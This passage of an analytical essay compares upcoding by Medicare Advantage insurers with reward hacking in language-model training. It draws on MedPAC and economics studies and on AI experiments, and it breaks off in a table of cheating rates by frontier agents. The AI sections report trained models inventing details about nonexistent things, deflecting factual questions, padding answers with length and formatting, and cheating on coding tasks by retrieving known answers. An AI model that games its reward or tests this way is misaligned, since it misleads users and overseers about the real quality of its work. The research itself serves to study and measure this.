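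The closest CMS comes to resetting an insurer is barring it from enrolling new members. KFF Health News' *‘Dark Money’ Group Angles for Higher Medicare Advantage Payments* mentions, in a summary of related coverage, that CMS threatened to do this to Elevance Health's plans. Such a ban limits growth but doesn't remove what the company has learned about coding.

*Top-down management can’t fix upcoding in Medicare Advantage*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Medicare's corrections fail because they leave the incentive to upcode in place. It suggests that a uniform cut may push insurers that code modestly to record more diagnoses to keep up with their rivals. It offers no direct evidence of this from Medicare and relies on an analogy with interest-rate ceilings, where lenders that had charged less raised their rates to the limit. But competition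 does reward heavy coding, because insurers that code heavily can afford better benefits, which attract more enrollees. MedPAC reports that eight insurers had coding intensity above 20 percent in 2024, while 16 percent of enrollees were in plans below the level assumed in the coding adjustment.

Unlike an insurer, a single model in training has no competitors to keep up with, and its developer can change the incentive. This is the best reason to think the Medicare precedent is too pessimistic. But the developer still has to notice the gaming, and if training restarts with the same faulty reward, the model will probably learn the same tricks. Developers also compete with each other, so they may hesitate to retrain a model that is selling well.

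### Who defends the formula

In January 2026 CMS proposed to raise MA payments for 2027 by 0.09 percent, or about $700 million, not counting expected growth in risk scores. Its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), released in April, set the final increase at 2.48 percent, or more than $13 billion. Expected growth in risk scores brings the total to about $26 billion, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026).

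Most of the difference came from CMS's decision to delay updating the formula with more recent data. CMS said insurers needed time to adjust to the last revision. Insurers had also lobbied hard, though nobody outside the agency can say how much that influenced the decision. They didn't get everything they wanted, because CMS still excluded diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, a change it expects to lower payments by 1.5 percent.

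CMS received nearly 47,000 comments on the proposal. KFF Health News' *Medicare Advantage ‘Dark Money’ Group Attempts To Win Higher Payments* found that 82 percent of the 16,422 comments posted by mid-March matched a letter from Medicare Advantage Majority, a group that doesn't disclose its funders. A 90-year-old woman whose name was on four of the letters said she hadn't sent them and wasn't in MA. The group replied that she had filled in its form. But other signatories did support the letter. EsterAlicia Rose, a 75-year-old who works at a hotel front desk in Colorado, said she couldn't afford medical care without her plan.

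Enrollees like Rose have a stake in the overpayment because insurers share it with them. Cabral, Geruso and Mahoney (2018), in *Do Larger Health Insurance Subsidies Benefit Patients or Producers?*, used a sharp change in the law to estimate how much. For each extra dollar from Medicare, insurers cut premiums by 45 cents and added 9 cents of benefits. The premium cut ranged from 13 cents in the least competitive markets to 74 cents in the most competitive. Duggan, Starc and Vabson (2014), in *Who Benefits when the Government Pays More?*, found that only about a fifth of the extra money reached enrollees and that somewhat more than that went to profit.

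The $76 billion that MedPAC projects in extra spending for 2026 comes to roughly $2,200 per MA enrollee. If the older estimates still hold, each enrollee gets between $440 and $1,200 of that in lower premiums and better benefits. MedPAC calculates that the higher payments also add about $175 a year to the premium that everyone in Medicare pays for doctors' services. The average MA enrollee therefore comes out ahead, while people in traditional Medicare pay the $175 and get nothing in return. People in MedPAC's focus groups name the extra benefits as their main reason for choosing MA, so cutting the overpayment threatens benefits that millions of voters use.

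Their fear of losing benefits is reasonable. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Insurers say their 2027 Medicare Advantage offerings preserve benefits*, reports that the largest insurers are reducing dental allowances and premium refunds for 2027 to restore their margins, even though Medicare is paying them more. But lower payments don't always reduce benefits. The money for extra benefits reached a record $2,660 per enrollee in 2026, after the stricter formula had taken full effect, because insurers lowered their bids.

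Insurers also contest the measurements and go to court. On the day of MedPAC's March report, Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance, reminded readers that the commission's figures were only estimates. Health Capital Topics reports that the alliance has endorsed an editorial calling for Congress to defund the commission. In October, Centene joined a growing number of insurers suing CMS over their quality scores, which also affect payment, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings*.

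Unlike an insurer, a model in training can't lobby Congress, and its developer can change the reward overnight without asking anyone. Medicare is therefore too pessimistic a precedent for corrections made before release. After release, some customers may enjoy the model's flattery and object when it stops, and the developer profits from their enjoyment. The developer then starts to resemble the insurer, and the politics of Medicare become more relevant than its risk-adjustment formula.

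### Where the two views part

These differences don't all favour one side, so evidence has to decide how far the precedent holds. Four questions would separate the views:

- **How much of a higher score is real?** If gaming comes from the gap between measure and purpose, part of the rise should be empty in both settings. If it depends on a profit motive, trained models should show much less of it.
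- **Does revising the measure work?** Insurers can look for the next gap and lobby against the revision. A developer can retrain the model, which should make revision more effective unless training keeps finding new gaps.
- **Do audits and penalties work?** An insurer can weigh a fine against the revenue. A penalty in training changes the model directly, and might remove the gaming or only the kinds that the audit detects.
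- **Does training make a model seek the score?** If Turner is right, it mostly leaves habits that happened to score well. If it produces models that work out what the grader rewards and pursue that, the largest difference between a model and an insurer disappears.

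## How much of the higher Medicare scores was gaming

In 2024, risk scores in Medicare Advantage were about 14 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, according to MedPAC. Some of the difference came from false diagnoses, and some probably came from real illness that traditional Medicare would not have recorded. To work out how much was gaming, researchers first need to know what the same people would have scored in traditional Medicare. Nobody can observe this, because a person is in only one programme at a time. Comparing the programmes' averages doesn't settle it either, because healthier or sicker people may prefer Medicare Advantage.

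### What a county's average score reveals

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) avoids this problem by looking at average scores across whole counties. When people move from traditional Medicare to MA, the average score in each programme can change, but the county still has the same people with the same illnesses. Its average score should therefore stay the same if both programmes record illness in the same way.

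In an invented county of ten people, five are healthy and would each score 0.6 in traditional Medicare, and five are ill and would each score 1.4. At first, only two people, both healthy, are in Medicare Advantage. Then one healthy person and one ill person join.

| | MA average | Traditional Medicare average | County average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same coding, before the move | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
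| Same coding, after the move | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| MA adds 0.1 to each score, before | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| MA adds 0.1 to each score, after | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

In the first two rows, the MA average rises by a third without any extra coding, and the county average stays at 1.00. In the last two rows, the county average rises by 0.02 as MA's share grows from 20 to 40 percent. Dividing 0.02 by 0.20 gives 0.1, the amount MA adds to each score. The result would be the same whichever two people had moved.

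Geruso and Layton applied this idea to 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011. MA's share of Medicare members doubled nationally between 2005 and 2011, after Congress created a drug benefit that insurers could combine with MA. The share grew much faster in some counties than in others. They compared changes within each county, adjusting for national changes, state trends and the ages of the county's Medicare members.

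Someone who joins MA in January keeps a score based on traditional Medicare's records for the rest of that year, so any extra coding by MA plans should raise a county's average score a year after MA enrollment grows. When MA's share rose by 10 percentage points, the county's average score rose by 0.64 percent the next year and hardly at all in the same year. Joining MA therefore raised a person's score by about 6.4 percent. Including the effect after a second year brought the increase to 8.7 percent.

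Worsening health in the places where MA was growing is unlikely to explain the higher scores. To raise the average score by 6.4 percent through diabetes alone, 39 percent of Medicare members would have had to develop it. Death rates among older people didn't follow MA's growth, and neither did cancer rates in an independent registry that covered about a quarter of older people. The part of the risk score based on age and sex, which insurers can't influence, didn't follow it either.

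The economists also tracked about 45,000 people in Massachusetts as they moved from private insurance into Medicare at 65. Before that age, the scores of people who later joined MA and people who later chose traditional Medicare moved in parallel. Afterwards, the MA members' scores rose by 4.7 to 5.8 percent more on average, and the gap reached about 10 percent after three years. These figures probably understate the effect because the claims data leave out diagnoses from chart reviews. The sample covers only one state, and its traditional Medicare members all had supplementary insurance. Still, the two methods have little in common and produce similar estimates.

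### Who employs the doctor

The 6.4 percent is an average over plans with very different ties to doctors. Geruso and Layton found that scores were about 10 percent higher in health maintenance organisations, which have the closest ties to their doctors, about 7 percent higher in looser networks, and 16 percent higher in plans owned by doctors' groups or hospital systems. Getting doctors to record more diagnoses is presumably easier when they and the insurer are the same business, though the economists can't rule out that other differences between the plans explain the gap.

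UnitedHealth is the reverse case, an insurer that owns medical practices. MedPAC cites a recent working paper by Meyers and colleagues that comes closer to this case. They followed doctors who joined corporate primary care practices, which are often tied to MA insurers by ownership or by contracts that share the insurer's revenue. The risk scores of these doctors' MA patients rose 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. The patients didn't use correspondingly more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions didn't rise. If the doctors had been finding and treating neglected illness, at least one of those measures should have gone up.

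Geruso and Layton found no significant difference between for-profit and non-profit plans. This fits poorly with the view that gaming requires a profit motive, although non-profit insurers can also use the money.

### MedPAC's estimate

MedPAC uses a simpler method. It groups people by age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution, and assumes that people in the same group are equally ill on average in both programmes. Suppose women aged 75 to 79 in one such group had average risk scores of 0.90 in traditional Medicare and 0.99 in MA. MedPAC would attribute the whole 10 percent difference to coding. It counts the coding difference for new Medicare members as zero because their scores don't depend on diagnoses. Adding more characteristics made little difference to the overall result, and an older method that followed matched groups over time gave similar estimates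 for 2007 to 2021.

By this method, coding intensity was 17 percent in 2023 and 14 percent in 2024. MedPAC projects that it will fall to 12 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2026, mainly because of the new payment formula. CMS's 5.9 percent cut to scores offsets part of the excess. Using the unrounded 2026 projection of 10.3 percent, scores remain about 4 percent too high after the cut (1.103 × 0.941 = 1.038). CMS would have to cut scores by 9.3 percent to bring the average down to traditional Medicare's level.

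The 4 percent is one of three parts of the $76 billion that MedPAC projects in extra spending.

| Part of the 2026 estimate | Share of traditional Medicare spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection and coding | −1% | −3 |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +57 |
| Coding, after CMS's cut | +4% | +22 |
| Total | +14% | +76 |

The commission measures selection from traditional Medicare's records, which insurers' coding doesn't affect, so it doesn't count the same dollars twice.

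Insurers' bids offer a rough check on the total. If coding and selection had no effect, the bids would imply that insurers can provide the same care for 28 percent less than traditional Medicare. Three recent studies estimated the saving at only 12 to 16 percent. With coding and selection included, MedPAC's figures imply 18 percent, which is much closer to the studies' estimates. One of the three studies is by Inovalon, whose research insurers promote. Two of the three used small, unrepresentative samples, so the check can show that some large effect is missing from the bids but can't confirm its exact size.

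Other researchers get somewhat higher figures for coding than MedPAC does. Curto and colleagues estimated 8.4 percent for 2014. For 2021, Kronick and colleagues estimated 17.4 percent, and Jacobs and Layton estimated 18.6 percent from people who had switched programmes. Geruso and Layton's 6.4 percent is lower than all of these, but it covers an earlier period and only the first year in MA.

MedPAC's projections are less reliable than its estimates for past years. In March 2025 it projected coding intensity of 16 percent for 2025, then lowered the figure to 12 percent a year later. Slower growth in coding and new data on the formula's actual effect on scores each accounted for nearly half of the change. MedPAC projects 10 percent for 2026 without explicitly accounting for insurers adapting to the new formula, so the figure could be too high or too low.

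### Why the spread between insurers matters

Coding intensity at the ten largest Medicare Advantage insurers ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it in 2024. Under-recording in traditional Medicare can't explain this spread, because MedPAC compares every insurer with the same programme. Some of the spread may come from differences in health that age, sex and Medicaid status don't capture. But to explain the spread, those differences would have to be large, and the insurers with the most intensive coding would have to have the sickest enrollees.

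The spread also affects competition. MedPAC illustrates this with three hypothetical plans that serve identical people at the same cost of $900 a month. Plan B records more diagnoses than the other two. Plan Z has the top quality rating, which raises its benchmark (the most that Medicare will pay).

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | 3.5 stars | 3.5 stars | 5 stars |
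| Risk score | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Benchmark for an average person | $952 | $952 | $1,000 |
| Benchmark after applying the risk score | $923 | $981 | $970 |
| Monthly money for extra benefits | $15 | $52 | $49 |

Plan B can offer more than three times as much in extra benefits as Plan A, and slightly more than the plan with the best quality. Its scores are only 6 points higher than those of the other two plans, while the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten largest insurers is about 28 points. An insurer that wants to attract members might therefore do better to hire coders than to improve care, and CMS's uniform cut doesn't change that incentive.

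### What insurers say in reply

Insurers argue that traditional Medicare records too little illness. They are right about this, and MedPAC agrees.

In a study cited by MedPAC, Oseran and colleagues used medical records and laboratory results to measure how common several conditions actually were. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in MA than in traditional Medicare, though diabetes was. Yet Kronick and colleagues, whom MedPAC also cites, found that MA insurers report obesity 96 percent more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often.

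The extra reports of obesity therefore don't come from a heavier population, but they could still be true. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each programme are obese enough to qualify, and traditional Medicare records 20 of them. MA would then record about 39, which would be almost exactly right. Medicare would still overpay, as it did for Mr Smith. Under-recording in traditional Medicare is a good defence against a charge of lying, but it doesn't show the payments are correct.

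Insurers also say that fuller records help patients, because doctors can't treat a disease they haven't noticed. The Massachusetts data provide some support for this, since joining MA made people more likely to see a doctor at least once in a given six months. However, scores also rose faster in MA when Geruso and Layton looked only at periods in which people had received some care, so extra visits can't be the whole explanation.

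Their economic model suggests that insurers would search too much for diagnoses even if patients benefited from it. If each dollar an insurer spends on the search brings in 50 cents from Medicare, an insurer competing for members will keep spending until the last dollar is worth only 50 cents to those members, because Medicare covers the rest. The economists use "upcoding" for the entire difference in scores between the programmes, including the part that comes from services patients value, so their 6.4 percent figure is an estimate of coding intensity, not fraud.

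The most technical objections concern the comparison groups. In a report that two insurers' associations supported, FTI Consulting criticises MedPAC for estimating selection from traditional Medicare's data instead of MA's own records, and for leaving out people with kidney failure. The USC Schaeffer Center replies that MA's records are too incomplete to use for this, and that MedPAC has since added the kidney patients. MedPAC found that adding them made little difference to its overall estimate of coding. The reply's two writers aren't neutral, since one is a former vice chair of MedPAC and FTI had also attacked their research. But FTI's report doesn't offer an alternative estimate built from better data.

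Inovalon's study compared 10,287 people who joined MA at 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare, and concluded that MA attracts people with higher medical costs and reduces what Medicare spends. If MA members are sicker than others of the same age and sex, MedPAC is mistaking some of their illness for coding. The Schaeffer Center objects that the sample includes only people who had insurance for three years before 65 and then stayed in MA for two years, which leaves out people with disabilities and anyone who joined later.

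In Geruso and Layton's Massachusetts data, by contrast, future MA members had risk scores about 11 percent lower before they turned 65 than people who later chose traditional Medicare. If that were true everywhere, MedPAC would be underestimating the effect of coding. Neither sample represents the 35 million people now in MA, and MedPAC's assumption that the two groups are equally healthy falls between the two findings. That assumption is reasonable, but MedPAC's estimate depends on it more than on any other.

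### The argument over the 2026 figures

CMS officials published their own estimate early in 2026. They applied MedPAC's method to 2022, the latest year for which they had data. They estimated that if the new formula had been fully in force that year, coding would have raised payments by 1.5 to 2 percent after the coding adjustment. Under the formula Medicare used that year, both CMS and MedPAC estimated the increase at 10 percent.

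At 2026 spending levels, 1.5 to 2 percent would be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion, or about half of MedPAC's $22 billion. The Schaeffer Center considers the two estimates broadly consistent, because MedPAC's includes growth in coding after 2022 and CMS's doesn't. To get from CMS's range to 4 percent in four years, coding would have to grow by 0.5 to 0.6 points a year, which is less than the 0.7 points MedPAC observed between 2023 and 2024 under the old formula. No one yet knows whether coding will grow that fast under the new formula. The two agencies agree on the method and on the size of the past problem, so their disagreement is about the forecast.

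The insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance objected to the March report on broader grounds, calling it "one data point among many, not the definitive last word" (Becker's, *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, 2026). It also complained that MedPAC ignores the value of MA to its members. Two serving and two former commissioners made a similar case in 2024, rejecting MedPAC's estimates and stressing the programme's value.

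Michael Chernew, then MedPAC's chair, and Paul Masi, its executive director, answered that the commission is estimating a difference in spending. Dental cover may well be worth having, but it doesn't change how much more Medicare pays. They are right, but that also means the $76 billion alone isn't enough to tell whether MA is a bad bargain.

On 22 September, Chernew's successor, Amol Navathe, defended the commission's analysis at the alliance's own policy forum in Washington (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

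### Separating false reports from real illness

None of these estimates distinguishes a false diagnosis from a true one that traditional Medicare would have missed. Two overlapping groups of computer scientists have tried to improve on them with methods for estimating cause and effect.

In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) try to rank insurers by how willing they are to game. In their model, each insurer reports the diagnosis rate that maximises its payment minus a cost, which grows with the gap between the reported and true rates. Each insurer's gaming deterrence parameter multiplies this cost, so insurers with lower values game more.

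An insurer can report less disease than another and still exaggerate more. In the researchers' example, one insurer reports that 10 percent of its enrollees have a disease when 5 percent do. Another, whose enrollees are sicker, reports about 14 percent when 12 percent do. The researchers prove that nobody can calculate the deterrence parameter without knowing the true rates, but they can still rank the insurers by estimating how many diagnoses each would have reported for the other's enrollees.

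In a test of the ranking on simulated data with 20 organisations, an auditor who checked the seven most suspicious found 86 percent of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52 percent using a standard method that looks for unusual records. But the ranking counts any difference in diagnoses between similar people as gaming, so an insurer whose doctors were better at finding diabetes would look like an offender.

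Chang and colleagues didn't have private insurers' claims, so for their real-world test they ranked US states by how often providers in traditional Medicare diagnosed diabetes. States that ranked as heavier gamers tended to have more for-profit providers, and the strongest such correlation was 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036. This is weak evidence because the researchers compared the ranking with 104 statistics, and chance alone would produce three or four results at least that strong.

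*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to distinguish false diagnosis codes from real disease. A disease has consequences, such as a higher risk of death, that a false code does not. If an insurer adds false codes, people with the code will therefore die less often than expected for people with the disease.

Suppose that in traditional Medicare a disease raises the risk of dying within the year by 20 percentage points, compared with otherwise similar people. Among an insurer's enrollees, those with the code have a risk only 15 points higher than those without it. When the disease is equally dangerous to everyone, the calculation is:

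share of false codes = (true effect − effect among the insurer's enrollees) ÷ true effect

This gives (20 − 15) ÷ 20, or 25 percent, as the share of codes that aren't real. As a check, if three-quarters of the codes are real and add 20 points each, and the rest add nothing, the average is 15. The full method allows the danger to vary with people's age, sex and earlier diagnoses.

The researchers applied the method to people who had just switched from traditional Medicare to a private insurer, because insurers couldn't have influenced their earlier records. They estimated false reporting for two conditions that raised payment and two that didn't. The estimated rate was clearly above zero for the two that raised payment, including a form of malnutrition, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the other two. When they examined one of the conditions that raised payment at five insurers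 separately, two insurers had rates significantly above zero.

The strongest part of this evidence is that the method found signs of false reporting only among conditions that raise payments. Better care in MA could also weaken the link between a diagnosis and death, and so look like false reporting, but it should also affect conditions that don't raise payments.

Mild disease is a more serious problem. Zapzalka and colleagues assume that a disease is equally dangerous in both programmes after adjusting for people's recorded characteristics. If insurers screen healthy-looking people and find real but mild cases, those people will die less often than typical patients, and the method will count some of their diagnoses as false. In the example above, the method would still give 25 percent if every diagnosis were true but a quarter were too mild to affect anyone's risk of dying that year. The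 comparison with unpaid conditions doesn't rule this out, because insurers have a reason to screen mainly for conditions that raise payment.

The method also requires diseases that are fairly common and often fatal, so it is of little use for obesity or senile purpura, which seldom kill anyone within a year.

### Gaming, mispricing and what remains unknown

False diagnoses, such as diabetic cataracts in people with plastic lens implants, are clearly gaming. Most of the 25 percent rise in scores after doctors joined corporate practices was very probably gaming too, since neither care nor prescriptions rose with it.

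Other overpayments are only mispricing. If a doctor in MA records and treats a kidney disease that traditional Medicare would have missed, Medicare overpays, but the diagnosis serves its purpose. Favourable selection that comes from enrollees' own preferences is also mispricing, though nobody knows how much of it there is.

Some diagnoses fall between these. They are true, or at least plausible, but nobody seems to have acted on them. MedPAC finds that diagnoses recorded only in chart reviews and health risk assessments accounted for about $34 billion, or 8 percent, of payments to MA insurers in 2023. That is about half of that year's 17 percent coding intensity, and it is the closest thing to a measure of gaming in the scores. But it has the same gaps as the $50 billion estimate for the three years to 2021, so it could be too high or too low.

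The $22 billion for 2026 doesn't measure gaming either, because it includes accurate and useful diagnoses and counts only what remains after CMS's cut has offset about 60 percent of the rise in scores. Audit results can't provide the missing measure, because the medical record can fully support a diagnosis that traditional Medicare would never have recorded. Unsupported diagnoses also add nothing to coding intensity if they are equally common in both programmes. MedPAC says the overlap between overpayments from coding intensity and those from unsupported diagnoses is unknown.

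Sorting the middle group would require information that insurance records don't contain. Independent doctors could examine a random sample of people in both programmes and follow what happened to them. That would show which diagnoses were true and which changed anyone's care.

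## How much of a trained model's higher score is real

AI researchers can make the comparison that nobody can make in Medicare. They choose a score, called the gold reward, that they trust more than the reward model's, and apply it to a model's answers at every stage of training. If the gold reward rises along with the reward model's score, the answers have improved by that standard, but if only the reward model's score rises, training has just raised the proxy.

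### Quality that rises and then falls

The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, who used models from the GPT-3 series. Having people judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size) supplied the gold reward. It compared pairs of answers in place of human judges. The researchers then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons.

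They optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n selection, a short formula describes the gold reward:

gain in gold reward = αd − βd²

Here d is the square root of the drift from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The second term is the harm, and it grows faster than the improvement in the first term, an effect left out of the linear model of insurers and policies. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 150 answers raises the gold reward by 1.0, the maximum, while keeping the best of 22,000 raises it by only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for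 up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β log d), and the gold reward falls more slowly after its peak.

The regressional type of Goodhart's law can't explain the fall, because chance errors of that kind only make the gold reward rise more slowly.

Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold rewards, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but it didn't exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one did.

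### What share of the gain is empty

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures the part of a trained model's higher score that isn't real. (This is a different Wang from the one who wrote the survey of reward hacking with colleagues.) Economists use "rent" for income a firm extracts from the rules without producing anything of value. The study treats the policy as the firm, the reward model as its regulator, and any part of the score that the gold reward doesn't support as rent.

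The researchers built the policies and proxies from small open models in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For the gold reward, they averaged two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Policies from all three families answered 20,000 prompts, the gold reward compared the answers in pairs, and the proxies learned from those comparisons. Qwen proxies learned faster, so the researchers gave them less data than the Llama proxies. Both kinds of proxy then agreed with the gold reward on about 80 percent of new pairs, so overall accuracy can't explain differences between them.

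The researchers put both scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations of the starting policies' answers, and calculated what they call the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy score)

Suppose training raises the proxy score by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.2. The index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, so 40 percent of the gain in the proxy score is not real. An index of 0 means the whole gain is real, an index of 1 means none of it is, and an index above 1 means quality fell.

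For the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers paired each of two policies, Qwen and Llama, with each of two proxies from the same model families. After 600 training steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. It was higher for Llama than for Qwen under both proxies, which the researchers attribute to Llama's weaker starting policy, which left less real quality to gain.

Averages over a whole run don't show how the gain changes during training. In one run that paired a Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy, the index was 0.07 after 50 steps and 0.39 after 600. The proxy score rose steadily throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have seen that the gold reward stopped improving at about step 370. Nearly all of the later rise in the proxy score did not reflect real improvement.

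But quality mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, and the trained policies were still better than the ones they started from. Without audits, judges from a fourth model family preferred the trained Qwen policy's answers to the original policy's about two-thirds of the time. None of these runs would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the true reward to end up lower than it began.

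Wang and colleagues credit the drift penalty for the plateau. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall in runs without such a penalty. When Wang and colleagues cut the penalty to a fifth of its usual size, the gold reward dropped by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stricter penalties, but this was a single exploratory run and the drop was small. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the quality a model could reach at a given amount of drift.

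### Supplying what the reward model pays for

To find out what the policies had learned to do to score higher, the researchers asked them 300 factual questions. They also asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer about one of these would be that the model can't verify it.

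| Policy | Trained against | Empty share of score gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | not yet trained on a reward | none | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | not yet trained on a reward | none | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
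| Qwen | Llama proxy | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama proxy | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and the policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and its policies typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. The Llama policy had answered 35 percent of the same questions correctly before training, so these responses weren't admissions of ignorance.

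The evidence is stronger for the Llama proxy than for the Qwen proxy, because the starting policies already invented details in 83 and 95 percent of cases, which left little room for training against the Qwen proxy to make them worse. The score differences at the start of training also fail to predict one of the results. On the Llama policy's original answers, the Llama proxy scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, yet training against that proxy cut the policy's rate of invention from 95 to 30 percent. Deflecting the question may have scored higher than either, but the published score differences compare invented details only with honest uncertainty.

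The share of the empty gain that came from style also depended on the proxy. The researchers used automatic rewrites to remove one feature at a time from the trained policies' answers, then scored the results. Headings, bullet points and similar formatting accounted for 35 percent of the empty gain when both policy and proxy were Qwen, but at most 4 percent under the Llama proxy. Longer answers were associated with a further 14 to 30 percent, depending on the pairing. In the most extreme case, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens (pieces of text). Together, length and the features that the rewrites removed explain no more than half of the empty gain.

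Insurers also recorded more of the diagnoses that paid more, such as senile purpura and diabetic cataracts, but they could look up the payment for each one. The trained models were never told how much each feature of their output would raise their score, and even the researchers had to work this out by comparing scores. The models still learned to produce the features that raised it, because training reinforced whatever happened to score well. That counts against the view that gaming depends on a profit motive.

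Training had little effect on flaws that the proxies didn't reward. When a user suggested a wrong answer, policies often adopted it, both before and after training. The two proxies scored these answers about the same as others, while the gold reward scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training therefore gave policies no incentive to agree with the user, and their tendency to do so changed by at most 9 percentage points. Zapzalka and colleagues found a similar pattern among insurers, with signs of false reporting only for conditions that raised payments.

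A developer can therefore learn something about what training will do by checking what the reward model scores too highly, as Wang and Huang propose with their distortion index. Listing every fault the reward model fails to detect would be less useful for this, because most of those faults may never increase during training.

### More data, and faults that the gold reward shares

Reward models trained on more data waste less of the gain. Under best-of-n selection with 64 answers, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. But choosing the best of 64 answers changes the policy relatively little. Its drift is at most about 3.2, while the reinforcement learning runs ended at drifts of 112 to 261. Extra data probably helps in reinforcement learning too, but the experiment didn't test how much.

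The 41 to 66 percent range may therefore overstate the waste at a large developer, whose reward models are trained on far more than the 3,000 comparisons used for the Qwen proxy in those runs. The policies were also small by current standards, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, but there is some evidence that larger models behave similarly. In three series of public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common when developers trained on preferences, then stayed level when they switched to automatic checks. The extra formatting may have been useful, though.

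A different weakness of the experiment means the true waste could be larger than measured. The gold reward is itself a model, and the proxies were trained on its verdicts, so the index measures only the loss from copying the gold reward imperfectly. A developer's reward model learns from people or other AI models, which also make mistakes. If the gold reward and the proxy share a fault, such as overrating a confident tone, the index counts the resulting gain as real quality. The judges from the fourth family agreed with the gold reward on about 86 percent of pairs, which makes a gross error unlikely but can't rule out a fault that all these models share.

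### When the warning score fails too

When questions have known answers, those answers can serve as the gold reward in place of a model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. As the reward rose, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 7.2 percent.

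The share of the model's responses that ended with a clear yes or no fell from 90 percent before training to 10.9 percent afterwards. It was right on 66 percent of the 35 or so questions that it still answered, but that is too few questions to tell whether it had become better or worse at law.

Sahoo and Shenk had also built a warning score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly. Training never rewarded this score directly, but it did reward length, which almost entirely determined the score. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, for nearly every response, so it could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. A second check tested whether case names had a plausible form. The researchers extracted 12 names after training, and all of them passed, including five copies of "Boxx v. Long", which they suspect is a memorised pattern.

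Hospitals' case-mix index has the same defect when used as evidence that patients are sicker. Researchers can't use a measure to detect gaming if it rises for the same reasons as the measure they suspect.

Even a score that depends on correct answers can miss a failure like this. Sahoo and Shenk's "true reward" gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for no answer. Before training, the model was right on 50 percent of questions and wrong on 40 percent, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it was right on about 7 percent and wrong on about 4 percent, for an average of 0.03. The score barely changed, although the model had become useless because it left about 89 percent of questions unanswered.

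This is one small study with a single training run, and it capped responses at 256 tokens. The instructions put the yes-or-no answer at the end, so the cap may have cut the answer off once the responses grew long. In that case the model never learned to avoid answering, although the reward for length would still have caused the missing answers.

### How often leading models cheat now

Leading models now do much of their work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of just writing answers. Researchers who test them usually count how often they cheat. Rogero (2026) collected results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The results include figures from METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models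 on cybersecurity challenges in *Every Model Cheats*. The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

| Tester | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Attempts at a set of coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat | about 80% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
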